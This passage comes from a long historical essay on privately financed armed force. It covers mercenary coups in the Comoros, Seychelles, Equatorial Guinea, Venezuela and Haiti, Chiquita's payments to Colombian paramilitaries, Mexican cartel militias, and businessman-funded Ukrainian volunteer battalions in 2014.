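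The labour law was probably the most important cause, although it worked slowly. In 1892 Carnegie's company could break a strike, blacklist the leaders and be rid of the union for decades. Under the Wagner Act, breaking a strike by force no longer settled the dispute, because the National Labor Relations Board could order the employer to take workers back and pay them for lost time. Republic fought the board in court for years. By then the country was rearming, manufacturers wanted uninterrupted production and government contracts, and federal officials had far more power over both. Republic signed a contract with the steelworkers' union in 1942, five years after defeating its strike.

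## Men hired to overthrow a government: from Bob Denard to Operation Gideon

Since the 1970s, exiled politicians, private investors and foreign intelligence services have several times paid outsiders to carry out a coup, an attempt by a small armed group to seize control of a government. American employers who hired armed men, by contrast, wanted to win a dispute and then carry on business under the same government.

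In the usual plan, a backer pays a commander, who recruits a few dozen former soldiers. They arrive by surprise, capture or kill the president, and occupy the barracks, the airport and the radio station. A local politician then announces that he has taken over. Fifty men cannot defeat a national army, so the plan works only if the army stands aside, which it may do if its officers expect one another to accept the result. Foreign governments also have to accept it, or at least not send troops to reverse it.

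A coup appeals to backers with limited money because, if it succeeds, the target country pays most of the bill. The new president can pay the soldiers from the treasury, reward investors with contracts and pardon everybody involved. Frick's lawyers wanted a sheriff's permission before the guards landed at Homestead, but the organisers of a coup expect to authorise their own actions after taking power. Until then, they have only the cash they have raised, which is often very little.

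### Denard in the Comoros

Bob Denard was a former French sailor who had fought for hire in Congo, Yemen and elsewhere. In 1975 he helped Ali Soilih take control of the Comoros, a small group of islands off East Africa that had just declared independence from France under Ahmed Abdallah. Three years later Abdallah and a former vice-president, Mohamed Ahmed, paid Denard to remove Soilih.

According to The National Interest's *Meet Bob Denard*, Denard spent millions of dollars of the conspirators' money on recruits and weapons. When it ran out, he sold a garage he owned and took a stake in the venture. He bought a 200-foot trawler, sailed from France in March 1978 and landed near the Comorian capital, Moroni, on the night of 12 May. His men killed four guards and policemen on their way to Soilih. *Mercenary Coup in Comoros 1978* puts the force at fifty, most of them former French paratroopers.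 The historian Bruyere-Ostells, in *Le « temps local » des mercenaires (1978-1989)*, counts only 22 mercenaries, perhaps leaving out some of those on the ship. *Mercenary Coup in Comoros 1978* also reports that the regular army offered no resistance because Soilih had lost nearly all his popular support. Soilih died soon afterwards in circumstances that remain unclear.

Denard always maintained that French intelligence had approved the operation. He had good reason to say so, since he later faced trial in Paris, but Michel Roussin, chief of staff to the head of the service in 1978, told the court the same thing.

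Unlike most men hired for a coup, Denard's stayed afterwards and ran a new Presidential Guard. It began in 1979 with 200 Comorians and 20 foreigners, and by 1989 had about 700 men, some thirty of them European officers. South Africa, then under white minority rule and an international arms embargo, paid much of the cost. By Denard's account, it contributed about a billion CFA francs a year, which Bruyere-Ostells puts at roughly €4.8 million in today's money. Three-quarters came from the defence ministry, mainly from secret-service funds. In return, South African agents travelled on Comorian passports to buy weapons, and about ten signals specialists ran a listening post on the islands to intercept messages from Mozambique and Angola.

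The guard protected Abdallah from almost everyone else, but it was itself a danger to him. In 1985 some of its Comorian soldiers plotted against their European officers. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, South Africa was making peace with its neighbours, and France had commissioned a report that recommended dissolving the unit. On the night of 26 November the mercenaries staged a fake attack on the palace to persuade the president that he still needed them. In the argument that followed, Bruyere-Ostells writes, one of them killed him in his office. Denard, the guard's commander, was in the room or close to it. A French jury acquitted him of the murder in 1999. Whoever fired, the guard had failed to protect the president. French troops landed in December, and the mercenaries left.

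Denard came back in September 1995 with 33 men and another ship. He again captured the president and took over the capital within hours. This time France did not want him in power and sent about 600 troops. Denard surrendered after about a week in power, and no French soldiers were killed. He had landed on the same islands with a similar number of men in 1978, when France wanted Soilih gone.

### The Seychelles, 1981

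The Seychelles, another group of islands in the Indian Ocean, had even fewer people. In 1977 between 60 and 200 supporters of the prime minister, France-Albert René, overthrew President James Mancham while he was in London. Mancham's exiled followers asked Mike Hoare, an Irish mercenary commander living in South Africa, to return him to power. Bruyere-Ostells notes that the planners had also considered hiring Denard.

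Hoare's financial troubles are unusually well documented because the UN Security Council's *Supplementary Report of the Security Council Commission of Inquiry* (1982) summarised his testimony at a later trial. He had first asked for $5 million. He cut his budget to $500,000, heard that the exiles had raised $400,000, and said he received $320,000. One of the exiles insisted they had paid him the full $400,000. The inquiry could trace no more than $200,000 of spending, and it treated Hoare's word with caution, as the trial judge had.

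Each ordinary recruit got 1,000 rand (then about $1,000) in advance and was promised ten times as much if the coup succeeded. Hoare was to receive 100,000 rand. The bonuses promised to the more than forty recruits exceeded all the money he said he had, so he could pay them only if the coup succeeded.

The small budget also meant that the men had to carry their rifles in their luggage. Hoare had planned to send the weapons ahead by sea, and he had told recruits that they would find them on the island. One soldier dropped out when he heard about the change. On 25 November 1981 Hoare and more than forty others landed at the international airport, posing as members of a beer-drinking club, with toys for orphans packed above the guns. Nearly all of them had passed through customs when an official searched a bag and found a rifle.

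The mercenaries fought at the airport for about six hours and failed to capture the nearby barracks. The exiles had promised a local resistance force of 400, which did not exist. When an Air India flight landed to refuel, most of the mercenaries boarded it and made the pilot fly them to South Africa. One Seychellois soldier and one of the attackers died.

It is doubtful that this was a private coup. South African soldiers had delivered the rifles to Hoare's house, and he had signed a receipt. The inquiry found that South Africa's intelligence service had known of his plans from the start. The *TRC Final Report*, from the South African commission that investigated abuses under apartheid, went further, concluding that senior intelligence officers had undertaken the operation themselves. It counted 54 participants, of whom 43 were serving or reserve South African soldiers or veterans of Rhodesian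 units.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission is less reliable on the mercenaries' trial. It says a South African court convicted only eight of the 43 men it tried, but the UN inquiry, which had the trial record, counted 42 convictions. Most of the 42 had to serve only six months. The South African government later paid René $3 million to release the men he had captured, over nine times what Hoare said he had received to overthrow him. South Africa had given Hoare weapons and soldiers but left him to find the cash and smuggle the guns. Because of this half-hearted support, it got most of the blame for the coup without having much control over it.

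### Equatorial Guinea, 2004

Equatorial Guinea, a small West African country, was a much richer prize because it had become a large oil producer. Teodoro Obiang had ruled it since 1979. In 2004 Simon Mann, a former officer in Britain's special forces, organised a plot to replace Obiang with Severo Moto, an opposition politician living in Spain.

The clearest outline of the plot comes from Obiang's lawyers, who sued the alleged plotters in London. *President of the State of Equatorial Guinea & Ors v Logo Ltd* (2005), a judgment of the England and Wales High Court, sets out their allegations without deciding whether they were true. They said Moto had agreed to pay Mann with state money, give him lucrative work in the country and protect him from prosecution. About 70 men, most of them South African special forces veterans, were to fly to the capital, Malabo, and join about 20 others already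 there. The weapons included 61 assault rifles, 20 light machine guns, ten grenade launchers and two mortars. Moto would wait in Mali and fly in once the attack had succeeded.

Several plotters admitted enough to make the outline credible. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty in South Africa in 2005 to helping finance the venture. He had transferred about $285,000 but said he thought it was for an air ambulance. He and three other investors allegedly contributed a total of about $2 million, but the other three denied involvement.

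The plot leaked when two former soldiers told Johann Smith, a South African security analyst who sometimes advised Obiang, that the organisers had approached them. Smith sent reports to contacts in British intelligence and the Pentagon in December 2003 and January 2004. Mann had ordered the weapons from Zimbabwe's state arms company. On 7 March, when he came to Harare airport to collect them, Zimbabwean police arrested him and the planeload of men. Police in Equatorial Guinea arrested the advance party, led by Nick du Toit, a day later. Mann and du Toit each eventually received a 34-year sentence there, and Obiang pardoned both in 2009.

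The investors were also at risk, because bank transfers leave evidence that can last for years after a coup. Obiang's lawyers obtained records from a bank in Guernsey where two companies linked to Mann had accounts. In *Equatorial Guinea v. Bank of Scotland International & Ors (Guernsey)* (2006), the Privy Council remarked that the records had already identified some of those involved.

### Operation Gideon, 2020

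Operation Gideon, an attempt to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had even less money in hand. The United States recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as the country's rightful president. In October 2019 his envoys signed an agreement with Silvercorp, a small Florida security firm run by Jordan Goudreau, a former US Army special forces soldier. The price was $212.9 million, to come mostly from Venezuela's future oil revenue. Silvercorp wanted $1.5 million up front. One of the envoys, J.J. Rendón, paid $50,000, and the two sides soon fell out. Guaidó denied having authorised the operation, and Goudreau later sued Rendón for the unpaid money.

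Goudreau went ahead anyway, with Venezuelan deserters training in camps in Colombia. By then he had no paying client who could call the operation off. Little about the plot was secret. In March 2020 Colombian police seized a shipment of the force's rifles, and a retired Venezuelan general who had helped to organise the camps said publicly that the rifles were his. That month Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful men in Maduro's party, named Goudreau on television. Maduro's government said that it had infiltrated the camps, and Cabello's broadcast makes that claim credible. The Associated Press published a long investigation of the plot on 1 May.

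About sixty men set out for the coast near Caracas in two boats. Venezuelan forces intercepted the first on 3 May and killed at least six men. The next day police and fishermen captured the second, whose passengers included two American veterans, Luke Denman and Airan Berry. Goudreau had stayed in Florida. A Venezuelan court sentenced both Americans to 20 years in prison, but Venezuela released them in a prisoner exchange in December 2023. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged Goudreau with smuggling weapons for the raid.

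### The killing of Haiti's president, 2021

Haiti's President Jovenel Moïse died on 7 July 2021 when hired men raided his home. The organisers worked largely from Florida. Newsroom America's *Federal Jury in Miami Convicts Fifth Defendant in Assassination of Haitian President* (2026) summarises the prosecution's case against one of them, Christian Emmanuel Sanon, a pastor who wanted to be president. According to prosecutors, he promised his partners government infrastructure contracts in return for money, logistics and help in kidnapping or killing Moïse. They also said that a Florida lender run by one partner, Walter Veintemilla, gave a $175,000 credit line to the security firm that hired the men. The force included 22 Colombians, many of them former soldiers.

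The raiders shouted that they were American drug agents and reached the president's bedroom with almost no resistance from his guards. According to US prosecutors, the conspirators had by then dropped Sanon in favour of a former judge. Neither had an army, a party or a police force ready to obey, so the conspirators had no means of taking over the government. Haitian police trapped many of the Colombians nearby within a day and killed three. The acting prime minister stayed in charge until the politician Moïse had chosen just before his death replaced him.

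The US courts have got further than Haiti's. In 2023 and 2024 a federal court in Florida gave life sentences to five men who had admitted the main conspiracy, and a sixth man got nine years on lesser charges. Juries have since convicted others, most recently Sanon on 18 November 2026. One of his offences was mounting an expedition against a friendly nation, the American legal term for what the nineteenth-century filibusters did. EconoTimes' *Miami Jury Convicts Florida Pastor in Haitian President's Assassination Case* (2026) reports that he was convicted on eight counts and will be sentenced on 10 February 2027, when he could get life.

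In Haiti, a judge indicted about fifty people in February 2024, including Moïse's widow, who was shot in the attack and denied any part in it. An appeals court threw out the indictment in October 2025 and ordered a new investigation. By September 2026, according to Scripps News' *18 suspects accused in the July 2021 killing of Haiti's president* (2026), 18 suspects were awaiting extradition to stand trial in Florida.

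### Why the Comoros fell

| Target | Backer | Known or alleged money | Hired force | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comoros, 1978 | Exiled politicians, with French approval | Millions of dollars | 22 to 50 | Night landing from a trawler | Abdallah returned to power |
| Seychelles, 1981 | Exiles and South African intelligence | $320,000 to $400,000 | 54 | Fly in as tourists with hidden rifles | Customs found a rifle |
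| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | Private investors | About $2 million | About 90 | Collect arms in Zimbabwe, fly to Malabo | Arrests before the attack |
| Venezuela, 2020 | Opposition envoys, who withdrew | $50,000 of $212.9 million | About 60 | Land by boat, seize Maduro | Deaths and arrests on the coast |
| Haiti, 2021 | Florida businessmen and a would-be president | $175,000 in credit | 22 Colombians and others | Raid the president's home | President killed, power not taken |

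Small countries are easier to take, though Hoare failed in the Seychelles, which are smaller than the Comoros. Size mattered more in Venezuela, which had well over 100,000 soldiers. Sixty men in two boats could have succeeded there only if a large part of the army had changed sides. US forces used more than 150 aircraft to seize Maduro in January 2026.

Secrecy is hard to buy because the most useful recruits are experienced soldiers, who tend to know one another. Some of Mann's potential recruits knew a man who advised the government he planned to overthrow. Denard's party spent weeks together at sea, which probably helped keep his plan secret, and the foreign government that knew about it favoured it. Hoare's shortage of money made secrecy harder, since with a bigger budget his men would not have had to carry rifles in their luggage.

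The help of a foreign state was valuable too, although it did not guarantee success. In January 1977, a year before the Comoros coup, Denard led a larger force against the government of Benin in West Africa. France backed him covertly, and Morocco, Gabon, Togo and Ivory Coast also supported the attempt. The Beninese fought back, and he had to retreat the same day. Foreign support seems to matter most after a coup, when the new government needs another state to keep it in power or at least leave it alone. Denard had that support after his 1978 coup in the Comoros but not after the one in 1995.

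Of these targets, only the Comoros in 1978 had both an army that would not fight for the sitting president and a replacement whom people would accept. Abdallah had already led the country, and Soilih had become so unpopular that many Comorians welcomed the landing. Hoare had a former president to install but met soldiers who fought. In Haiti the guards barely resisted, but the conspirators had nobody whom the police would obey the next morning. A hired force can sometimes achieve surprise, but it can do very little about either of these other conditions. Even where both hold, the man who hires the force may come to depend on it, as Abdallah did. Wagner's mutiny in 2023 showed that a far stronger ruler can have the same problem.

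One success in five can't be taken as the success rate for all such plots, because it counts only the known ones, which were often exposed by a customs officer, a policeman or a talkative recruit. Plots that collapse before anyone buys a rifle leave little trace. Some successful ones may have passed for local uprisings because the hired men took their pay and went home. Denard stayed for eleven years and kept his papers, which is largely why historians know so much about him.

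## Paramilitaries paid for by landowners, companies and cartels in Colombia and Mexico

The armed groups that ranchers, banana companies and drug traffickers have paid in Colombia and Mexico were mostly local, unlike Denard's mercenaries, who came from abroad and depended on whoever was paying them. The strongest Colombian and Mexican groups soon stopped needing their first backers.

A contract with a security firm sets out a service, a price and an end date, and the firm's men leave if the client stops paying. Someone who regularly pays a local armed group has a vaguer arrangement, in which the group keeps rivals off his land and does not attack him itself. The group spends the money as it likes, usually on rifles and recruits, and uses them to take over towns, roads and smuggling routes. It can then tax everybody there, including people who never wanted its protection. The original payer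 now provides only a small part of its income but may not dare to stop paying, so it is hard to tell a buyer of protection from a victim of extortion. Courts in two countries have considered that question for almost twenty years in the case of one banana company.

### From death squads to licensed cooperatives

Colombia's left-wing guerrillas, the largest of which was the FARC, raised money by kidnapping landowners and taxing their farms. A law from the 1960s allowed the army to arm civilians against the guerrillas. In 1981, guerrillas kidnapped a sister of the Ochoa brothers, leading cocaine traffickers in Medellín. Traffickers then announced a group called Death to Kidnappers, which claimed in a leaflet that 223 traffickers had contributed money and men.

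Cattle ranchers around Puerto Boyacá, in the Magdalena valley, set up their own paramilitary groups with help from army officers. Drug traffickers who were buying ranches there became the groups' main funders, and in the late 1980s they brought in Yair Klein, a former Israeli officer, to train the gunmen. The targets soon included left-wing politicians and officials who investigated the traffickers. In 1989 gunmen from the region murdered twelve members of a judicial commission, and the government withdrew the legal basis for arming civilians.

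Landowners elsewhere also worked with death squads. A Colombian court has sentenced Santiago Uribe, a rancher and brother of former president Álvaro Uribe, for crimes against humanity (Boscawen, 2026, *Brother of Colombia ex-president sentenced for crimes against humanity*). The case concerned the Twelve Apostles, a group that killed supposed guerrilla sympathisers and petty criminals around the cattle town of Yarumal in the early 1990s.

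In 1994 the Colombian government again gave armed civilians a legal role by licensing rural security cooperatives, known as Convivirs, to help the army and police, mainly with information. There were more than 400 by 1997. Some were probably genuine, but in Urabá, the banana region near the Panamanian border, the paramilitary leader Carlos Castaño and his brothers used them to collect money. A plantation owner could now pay a paramilitary group by cheque and record the payment as a security expense.

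In April 1997 Castaño brought regional groups together as the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, or AUC. They drove guerrillas out of large areas, largely by massacring villagers they accused of supporting the guerrillas. In 2000 Castaño said on television that drugs provided about 70 percent of the organisation's income. Ranchers and companies had wanted protection from guerrillas, but many commanders now had their own cocaine businesses to protect. Castaño came to oppose the traffickers' influence, and in 2004 gunmen working for other commanders killed him.

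Between 2003 and 2006, more than 30,000 AUC members demobilised under an agreement with Álvaro Uribe's government. A 2005 law offered commanders five to eight years in prison in return for full confessions. Some mid-level commanders soon formed new groups. The most powerful, the Clan del Golfo, began in Urabá.

### Three cents a box

Chiquita Brands International, an American company based in Cincinnati, grew bananas in Urabá and near the port of Santa Marta through a subsidiary called Banadex. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2007), it began paying armed groups long before the AUC existed, funding the FARC and a smaller guerrilla group, the ELN, from about 1989 to 1997. The National Security Archive (2017), a research institute, traced more than $800,000 of these payments and warned that its totals were too low because the records had gaps.

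Company papers obtained by the National Security Archive (2011) show that Chiquita shifted its security payments from guerrillas toward Convivirs. In 1996 it paid $222,000, of which less than $22,000 went to a Convivir and the rest to guerrillas. For 1997 it budgeted $120,000 for Convivirs and $80,000 for guerrillas. Chiquita had also paid the army, and by 1993 it was doing so through a banana growers' association, at three cents per box shipped.

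The Convivirs in Urabá charged the same rate, three cents a box. Prosecutors told the Juzgado Sexto Penal del Circuito Especializado de Antioquia (2025), the criminal court that tried the Colombian case, that the exporting companies deducted this money each week from what they owed the growers, who had agreed to this in writing, and paid it into the Convivirs' bank accounts. Several of Chiquita's competitors did the same, so most of the industry was funding the force. Raúl Hasbún, who designed the scheme, was a banana grower who had become a paramilitary commander.

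Other companies contributed more than cash. Sur's *Los vínculos no secretos*, an article in a Colombian opinion magazine, quotes a finding that the timber company Maderas del Darién paid paramilitaries 20 to 30 million pesos a month from 2000 to protect its buildings and logging sites. The paramilitaries also used the company's radio repeaters to communicate.

Between 1997 and February 2004, Chiquita made more than 100 payments to the AUC, worth over $1.7 million. Sources disagree about what it got in return. Prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty to Making Payments* (2007) that the company never received any actual security services, meaning that no Convivir had sent it guards, patrols, dogs or fences. But in 2000 a company lawyer noted that paramilitaries in Santa Marta were supplying information on guerrilla movements through a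 front company that claimed to export farm products. Managers told him that they could not get the same level of support from the army. The National Security Archive concludes that Chiquita did benefit, and its evidence is strong. Guerrilla attack was the company's main danger, so it had good reason to want intelligence about guerrillas and an armed group that would drive them away.

Fiscalía General de la Nación's *11 años cárcel para empresarios bananeros por financiar el paramilitarismo en Urabá* (2025), a statement by Colombia's prosecution service, links the payments to murders, disappearances and forced displacement, and to the purchase of 3,000 AK-47 rifles and 5 million cartridges. The AUC also wanted to eliminate workers' movements it considered subversive, according to testimony by Hébert Veloza, a former commander, and employers could benefit from this without asking for it.

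### Buyer or victim

Chiquita has always maintained that it was a victim of extortion. In early 1997 Castaño met Banadex's general manager, Charles Keiser, and told him that the AUC was about to drive the FARC out of Urabá. American prosecutors accepted that Castaño also conveyed an unspoken threat. When the company's directors discussed the payments in 2000, one asked whether they could reduce the amount per box, but the notes of the meeting record no discussion of ending them.

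On 10 September 2001 the United States declared the AUC a terrorist organisation, which made the payments a crime under American law. In 2002 Chiquita began paying the Santa Marta group in cash. It disguised the money as extra income for a senior Banadex officer and paid the additional tax he owed on it. In February 2003 its outside lawyers told it to stop paying, and one noted that a duress defence "can wear out through repetition". In April Chiquita reported itself to the Justice Department. It then made another 20 payments, worth more than $300,000, before a new chief executive stopped them. It sold Banadex in June 2004.

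Chiquita pleaded guilty in March 2007 and paid a $25 million fine. According to AP, it had paid the AUC $825,000 after the group was designated a terrorist organization, and its Colombian operation earned $49.4 million over the same period. The fine was about half of those earnings, and the payments were less than 2 percent.

The plea provided nothing for the AUC's victims, whose families sued in Florida. On 10 June 2024 a jury found Chiquita liable in eight of nine test cases and awarded $38.3 million. According to the National Security Archive (2024), whose researcher testified for the families, Keiser admitted that Chiquita had begun paying Convivirs before he met Castaño, and that the meeting hardly affected its decision. The jurors found that the company had failed to prove either that the AUC threatened it or that it had no reasonable alternative. Chiquita told CBS News that the claims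 had no legal basis and that it would appeal.

The jury's award averaged almost $4.8 million for each family, but other families got far less. Sur's *Chiquita Brands, paramilitarismo y telaraña de impunidad* reports that 1,600 families settled separately for $3,404 for each death, or $1,324 if their documents were incomplete.

In October 2024 the trial judge upheld the verdict and refused to cap the damages, according to EarthRights International's *U.S. Court Upholds Landmark Jury Verdict for Victims of Paramilitary Violence*. Chiquita may do better on appeal, because two appeals judges questioned at a hearing on 30 January 2026 whether the jury had applied the right test of causation. According to Freshfields' *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026), a law firm's commentary, Chiquita argued that the families had to prove that the deaths would not have happened without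 its money. The families argued that it was enough that the company had substantially assisted the AUC and could foresee the harm. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

Colombia took longer to act against individuals. A prosecutor dropped the case in 2012 because he thought the executives had acted under coercion, but his superiors reopened it. In July 2025 Judge Diana Lucía Monsalve sentenced seven former Chiquita and Banadex officials, including Keiser, to 11 years and three months. She acquitted three men from Banacol, the company that took over Chiquita's operations. The seven could still appeal, and the court postponed their arrest until the judgment was final. *Details of the Sentence That Convicted Chiquita Executives for Financing the AUC* (Cote, 2025) reports that Monsalve reasoned that a threat excuses payment only if it is imminent and impossible to overcome.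 The company had not alerted the authorities, and it had hidden the payments in its books. She also criticised prosecutors for pursuing middle managers rather than the main directors.

Banadex's staff would probably have been in danger if the company had refused Castaño, whatever he said at the meeting. But that danger explains a few hurried payments better than seven years of them. Chiquita could have left Colombia, as it eventually did. Until then, it treated payments to the AUC as a business expense that it hoped to reduce.

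### Votes and military bases

The AUC survived even though Colombia's army was much larger. Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013), in *The Monopoly of Violence*, explain this by arguing that elections gave some politicians a reason to leave paramilitaries alone. In their model, an armed group prefers certain policies and can deliver votes by persuasion or threats. If a president it favours destroyed the group, he would lose those votes, which are worth most to him in areas where he would otherwise do badly.

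Acemoglu and colleagues compared how voting changed from 1991 to 2006 in Colombian municipalities with more and less paramilitary activity. Around 2002, when the AUC was openly seeking influence in Congress, areas where it was strong moved towards new parties outside the two traditional ones. Paramilitaries also tended to persist where they had delivered votes to Álvaro Uribe, the presidential candidate closest to them. The researchers call the relationship between the paramilitaries and the executive symbiotic, since the executive could provide laws and policies that the paramilitaries wanted. They also looked for evidence of such an exchange in congressional votes.

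Voting figures cannot show how much of this was coercion. People whose villages the FARC had terrorised might sincerely have preferred Uribe, who promised to defeat the guerrillas, and many left-wing voters in AUC areas had fled or died. The figures also cannot prove that any particular politician made a deal, but Colombian courts have since convicted about sixty members of Congress over paramilitary links.

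A later study, *The Real Winners* (Fergusson et al., 2020), compared towns where a left-wing candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. Such towns should otherwise be much alike, so the comparison separates cause from coincidence better than earlier work did. Narrow left-wing wins increased paramilitary attacks by almost one standard deviation. This fits the idea that the groups defended local elites' political interests as well as their land.

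The paramilitaries may also have gained from money meant for the army. Dube and Naidu (2014), in *Bases, Bullets and Ballots*, examined US military aid to Colombia, which rose sharply around 2000. Because Washington might send more aid when Colombia became more violent, they predicted aid to Colombia from changes in US military aid to countries outside Latin America, which Colombian violence could hardly have caused. They then compared municipalities with and without army bases.

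When aid rose, paramilitary attacks increased more in the places with bases than elsewhere, but guerrilla attacks did not. Paramilitaries also killed more people there in election years, especially where politics was competitive. In early estimates covering 1988 to 2005, Dube found that each 1 percent increase in aid raised paramilitary attacks by 1.5 percent more in base areas than elsewhere.

This comparison between places cannot show whether aid made Colombia as a whole more violent, because some groups may have moved their attacks closer to bases. It also does not show how the aid helped paramilitaries. Soldiers may have passed on weapons or information, or paramilitaries may have moved into areas that a better-equipped army had cleared. The first explanation is plausible because Chiquita's papers include a 1997 note by a company lawyer saying that the Convivirs had offices at military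 bases.

### The Zetas

The Gulf Cartel, which smuggled drugs through north-eastern Mexico, made the same mistake as Colombia's ranchers. In the late 1990s its head, Osiel Cárdenas, wanted bodyguards he could trust to protect him from his rivals. He recruited Arturo Guzmán Decena, an army special forces lieutenant, who brought in about thirty other deserters. They became known as the Zetas.

Cárdenas recruited soldiers the Mexican state had already trained, and he could easily pay them more than the army did. The Zetas killed his rivals, trained new recruits and took control of towns for the cartel. They began to earn their own money from extortion, kidnapping migrants and stealing fuel. Mexican soldiers captured Cárdenas in 2003, and Mexico extradited him to the United States in 2007. Without him, the Zetas had less and less reason to treat the cartel as their employer.

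In early 2010, after Gulf Cartel men killed a Zeta commander in the border city of Reynosa, the two organisations went to war. The Zetas could break away because they kept the skills Cárdenas had hired them for and, by then, also had territory to support them. The cartel had to ally with former enemies against a force it had created. The Zetas later split too, after the government killed or captured their main leaders in 2012 and 2013.

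### The growers of Michoacán

In the western state of Michoacán, growers were at first victims of the Knights Templar, a cartel that charged them for every kilo of limes or avocados and decided when they could harvest. On 24 February 2013, armed residents drove the cartel's men out of two towns. Hipólito Mora, a lime grower, led the uprising in La Ruana, and José Manuel Mireles, a doctor, became the spokesman in nearby Tepalcatepec.

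Growers and ranchers gave the self-defence groups cash, pickup trucks and guns. Some gave money they would otherwise have paid the Templars, so they could join the rising without spending more. Some groups also took over orchards that the cartel had seized. Within a year the groups had spread through much of the state's lowlands and surrounded Apatzingán, the Templars' stronghold. The federal government first tried to disarm them, then in January 2014 agreed to absorb them into official forces. A few thousand members joined a new rural police force that May. Police arrested Mireles the next month for carrying illegal weapons.

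As the movement grew, it accepted Templars who had changed sides. It was unclear where some groups got their rifles, but many people suspected the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, a rival that stood to gain from the Templars' defeat, of supplying them. In December 2014 Mora's men fought another self-defence group at La Ruana, and eleven people died, including his son. Gunmen killed Mora in 2023. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged Juan José Farías, formerly a prominent member of the Tepalcatepec movement, with leading an alliance of drug traffickers called United Cartels.

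The growers' money achieved its immediate purpose, the collapse of the Templars, but it did not end extortion. In October 2025 gunmen murdered Bernardo Bravo, the leader of the lime growers around Apatzingán, who had spoken out against the payments that gangs still demanded. The avocado town of Tancítaro did better for several years with a local force that growers and the municipality jointly funded. Its guards answered to a public authority and to the town, unlike most of the groups in the lime country.

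### Foreign veterans and drones

The cartels still recruit trained soldiers, increasingly from abroad. The Zetas hired former Guatemalan special forces soldiers, and Mexican groups now recruit Colombian veterans, who retire young on small pensions. In May 2025 a mine killed several Mexican soldiers in Michoacán. The authorities soon arrested twelve Colombians and said nine of them had served in the military. Some Colombian recruits have said they answered advertisements for security guards and learned who their real employer was only when they arrived, much as Holway did at Homestead.

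Drones have made some military skills easier to buy. By 2021 the Jalisco cartel and its rivals in Michoacán were dropping small bombs from commercial drones. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks with explosive drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023. In August 2024 the ministry acknowledged for the first time that such bombs had killed soldiers. The attacks have also spread to cities, and in October 2025 explosive drones hit a state prosecutors' office in Tijuana.

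In 2025 Ukraine's security service was reportedly investigating whether some Latin American volunteers had joined the country's foreign units to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones for cartels. A pilot steers an FPV drone into its target through a video headset. This takes more practice than dropping a bomb from a hovering drone, which requires little training, and the war in Ukraine has produced thousands of people who can do it. The public evidence about the volunteers comes mainly from anonymous intelligence sources, so the number involved is unknown.

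Officials can also exaggerate the threat. In February 2026 the US government closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for several hours and blamed cartel drones. Reporters traced the closure to a dispute between American agencies over the use of an anti-drone laser.

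## Businessmen who paid for battalions in Ukraine in 2014

Ukraine's army, unlike Colombia's, was so weak in the spring of 2014 that the government needed privately funded units to do much of its fighting. Protesters on Kyiv's Maidan, or Independence Square, had toppled President Viktor Yanukovych in February. Russia then seized Crimea, and in April Russian-backed separatists took over towns in Donbas, the industrial region in the east. The Russian company Wagner began in the same war, fighting on the separatists' side.

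Ukraine's defence minister told parliament that at most 6,000 of the military's 134,000 troops were ready for combat, according to *Fighting on behalf of the state* (Bukkvoll, 2019). Several generals said they would not "make war on the people". *Heroes or Villains?* (Puglisi, 2015) cites an interior ministry estimate that at least a quarter of the police and security forces in Donbas had gone over to the separatists.

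Volunteers, many of them from the protesters' self-defence groups, began to organise without waiting for the government. A politician from Donetsk, Konstantin Mateichenko, got official approval for a battalion but no weapons. He texted the interior minister, Arsen Avakov, that half his men would go to the front as partisans unless they were armed by the end of the following week. He got the weapons soon afterwards. The army's General Staff opposed the use of volunteers, but Avakov would rather have such men inside his ministry than outside it. Ukraine's military prosecutors later counted 37 battalions, and other counts reach almost 50. Avakov put their strength at 7,000 fighters in September 2014.

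### What the state gave and what donors gave

The state's main contribution was legal status. On 1 April parliament had ordered illegal armed groups to disarm, so a battalion had to come under a ministry. The defence ministry took in territorial defence battalions, while the interior ministry had special police battalions and the reserve battalions of the new National Guard. According to Puglisi, the ministries armed and trained these units and regional budgets nominally paid for them, but civic groups and local businesses supplied nearly all their other equipment.

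The battalions were short of weapons at first. One volunteer interviewed in *Crowdsourced War* (Hunter, 2018) said that only four of the twelve men in his squad had rifles in their first operation. The volunteers often had more food and fuel than the army and traded these supplies to soldiers for guns and grenades. The army kept its tanks and artillery because it did not trust the battalions with them.

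Much of the private money came in small amounts. Dunnett wrote in *Ukraine Shadow Army* that the battalions at first lived on their members' savings, and some also received donations. Semen Semenchenko and Natalia Veselova, an experienced fundraiser, started the Donbas Battalion through Facebook. It collected small deposits in its bank account and had about 350 fighters within two months. A website called People's Project raised money for sniper rifles and ten remotely operated machine guns, and made the units prove they had received the goods. The regular army also appealed to the public, and raised $3 million in three days through a phone number that collected 51 cents per text message.

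Richer donors could pay for whole units. In spring 2014, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, wrote that wealthy businessmen were financing new forces for the insolvent Ukrainian state, and called the arrangement a public-private partnership. The best known of these businessmen was Ihor Kolomoisky.

### Kolomoisky's battalions

Kolomoisky had made his money in banking, energy and television, and Forbes put his fortune at $1.8 billion in 2014. On 2 March that year the new government appointed him governor of Dnipropetrovsk. The region borders Donetsk, and he had a lot to lose if the separatists reached it.

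In April 2014 Kolomoisky's administration offered bounties, which news reports put at $10,000 for each captured Russian agent and less for surrendered weapons. There seems to be no reliable record of how much he paid out. The usual figure for his spending on the Dnipro Battalion is $10 million. The Wall Street Journal reported it in June 2014, but Hunter calls it a rumour. Dnipro's fighters earned 4,200 hryvnias a month (about $350 at the time), while those in the Donbas Battalion earned 900, paid irregularly. Many newspapers gave Dnipro 2,000 men, but its press secretary told Hunter it had about 500. Wages for 500 men would have cost about $175,000 a month, so if Kolomoisky had spent $10 million by June, nearly all of it must have gone on other things, such as equipment and training. Despite his funding, Dnipro also asked the public for donations.

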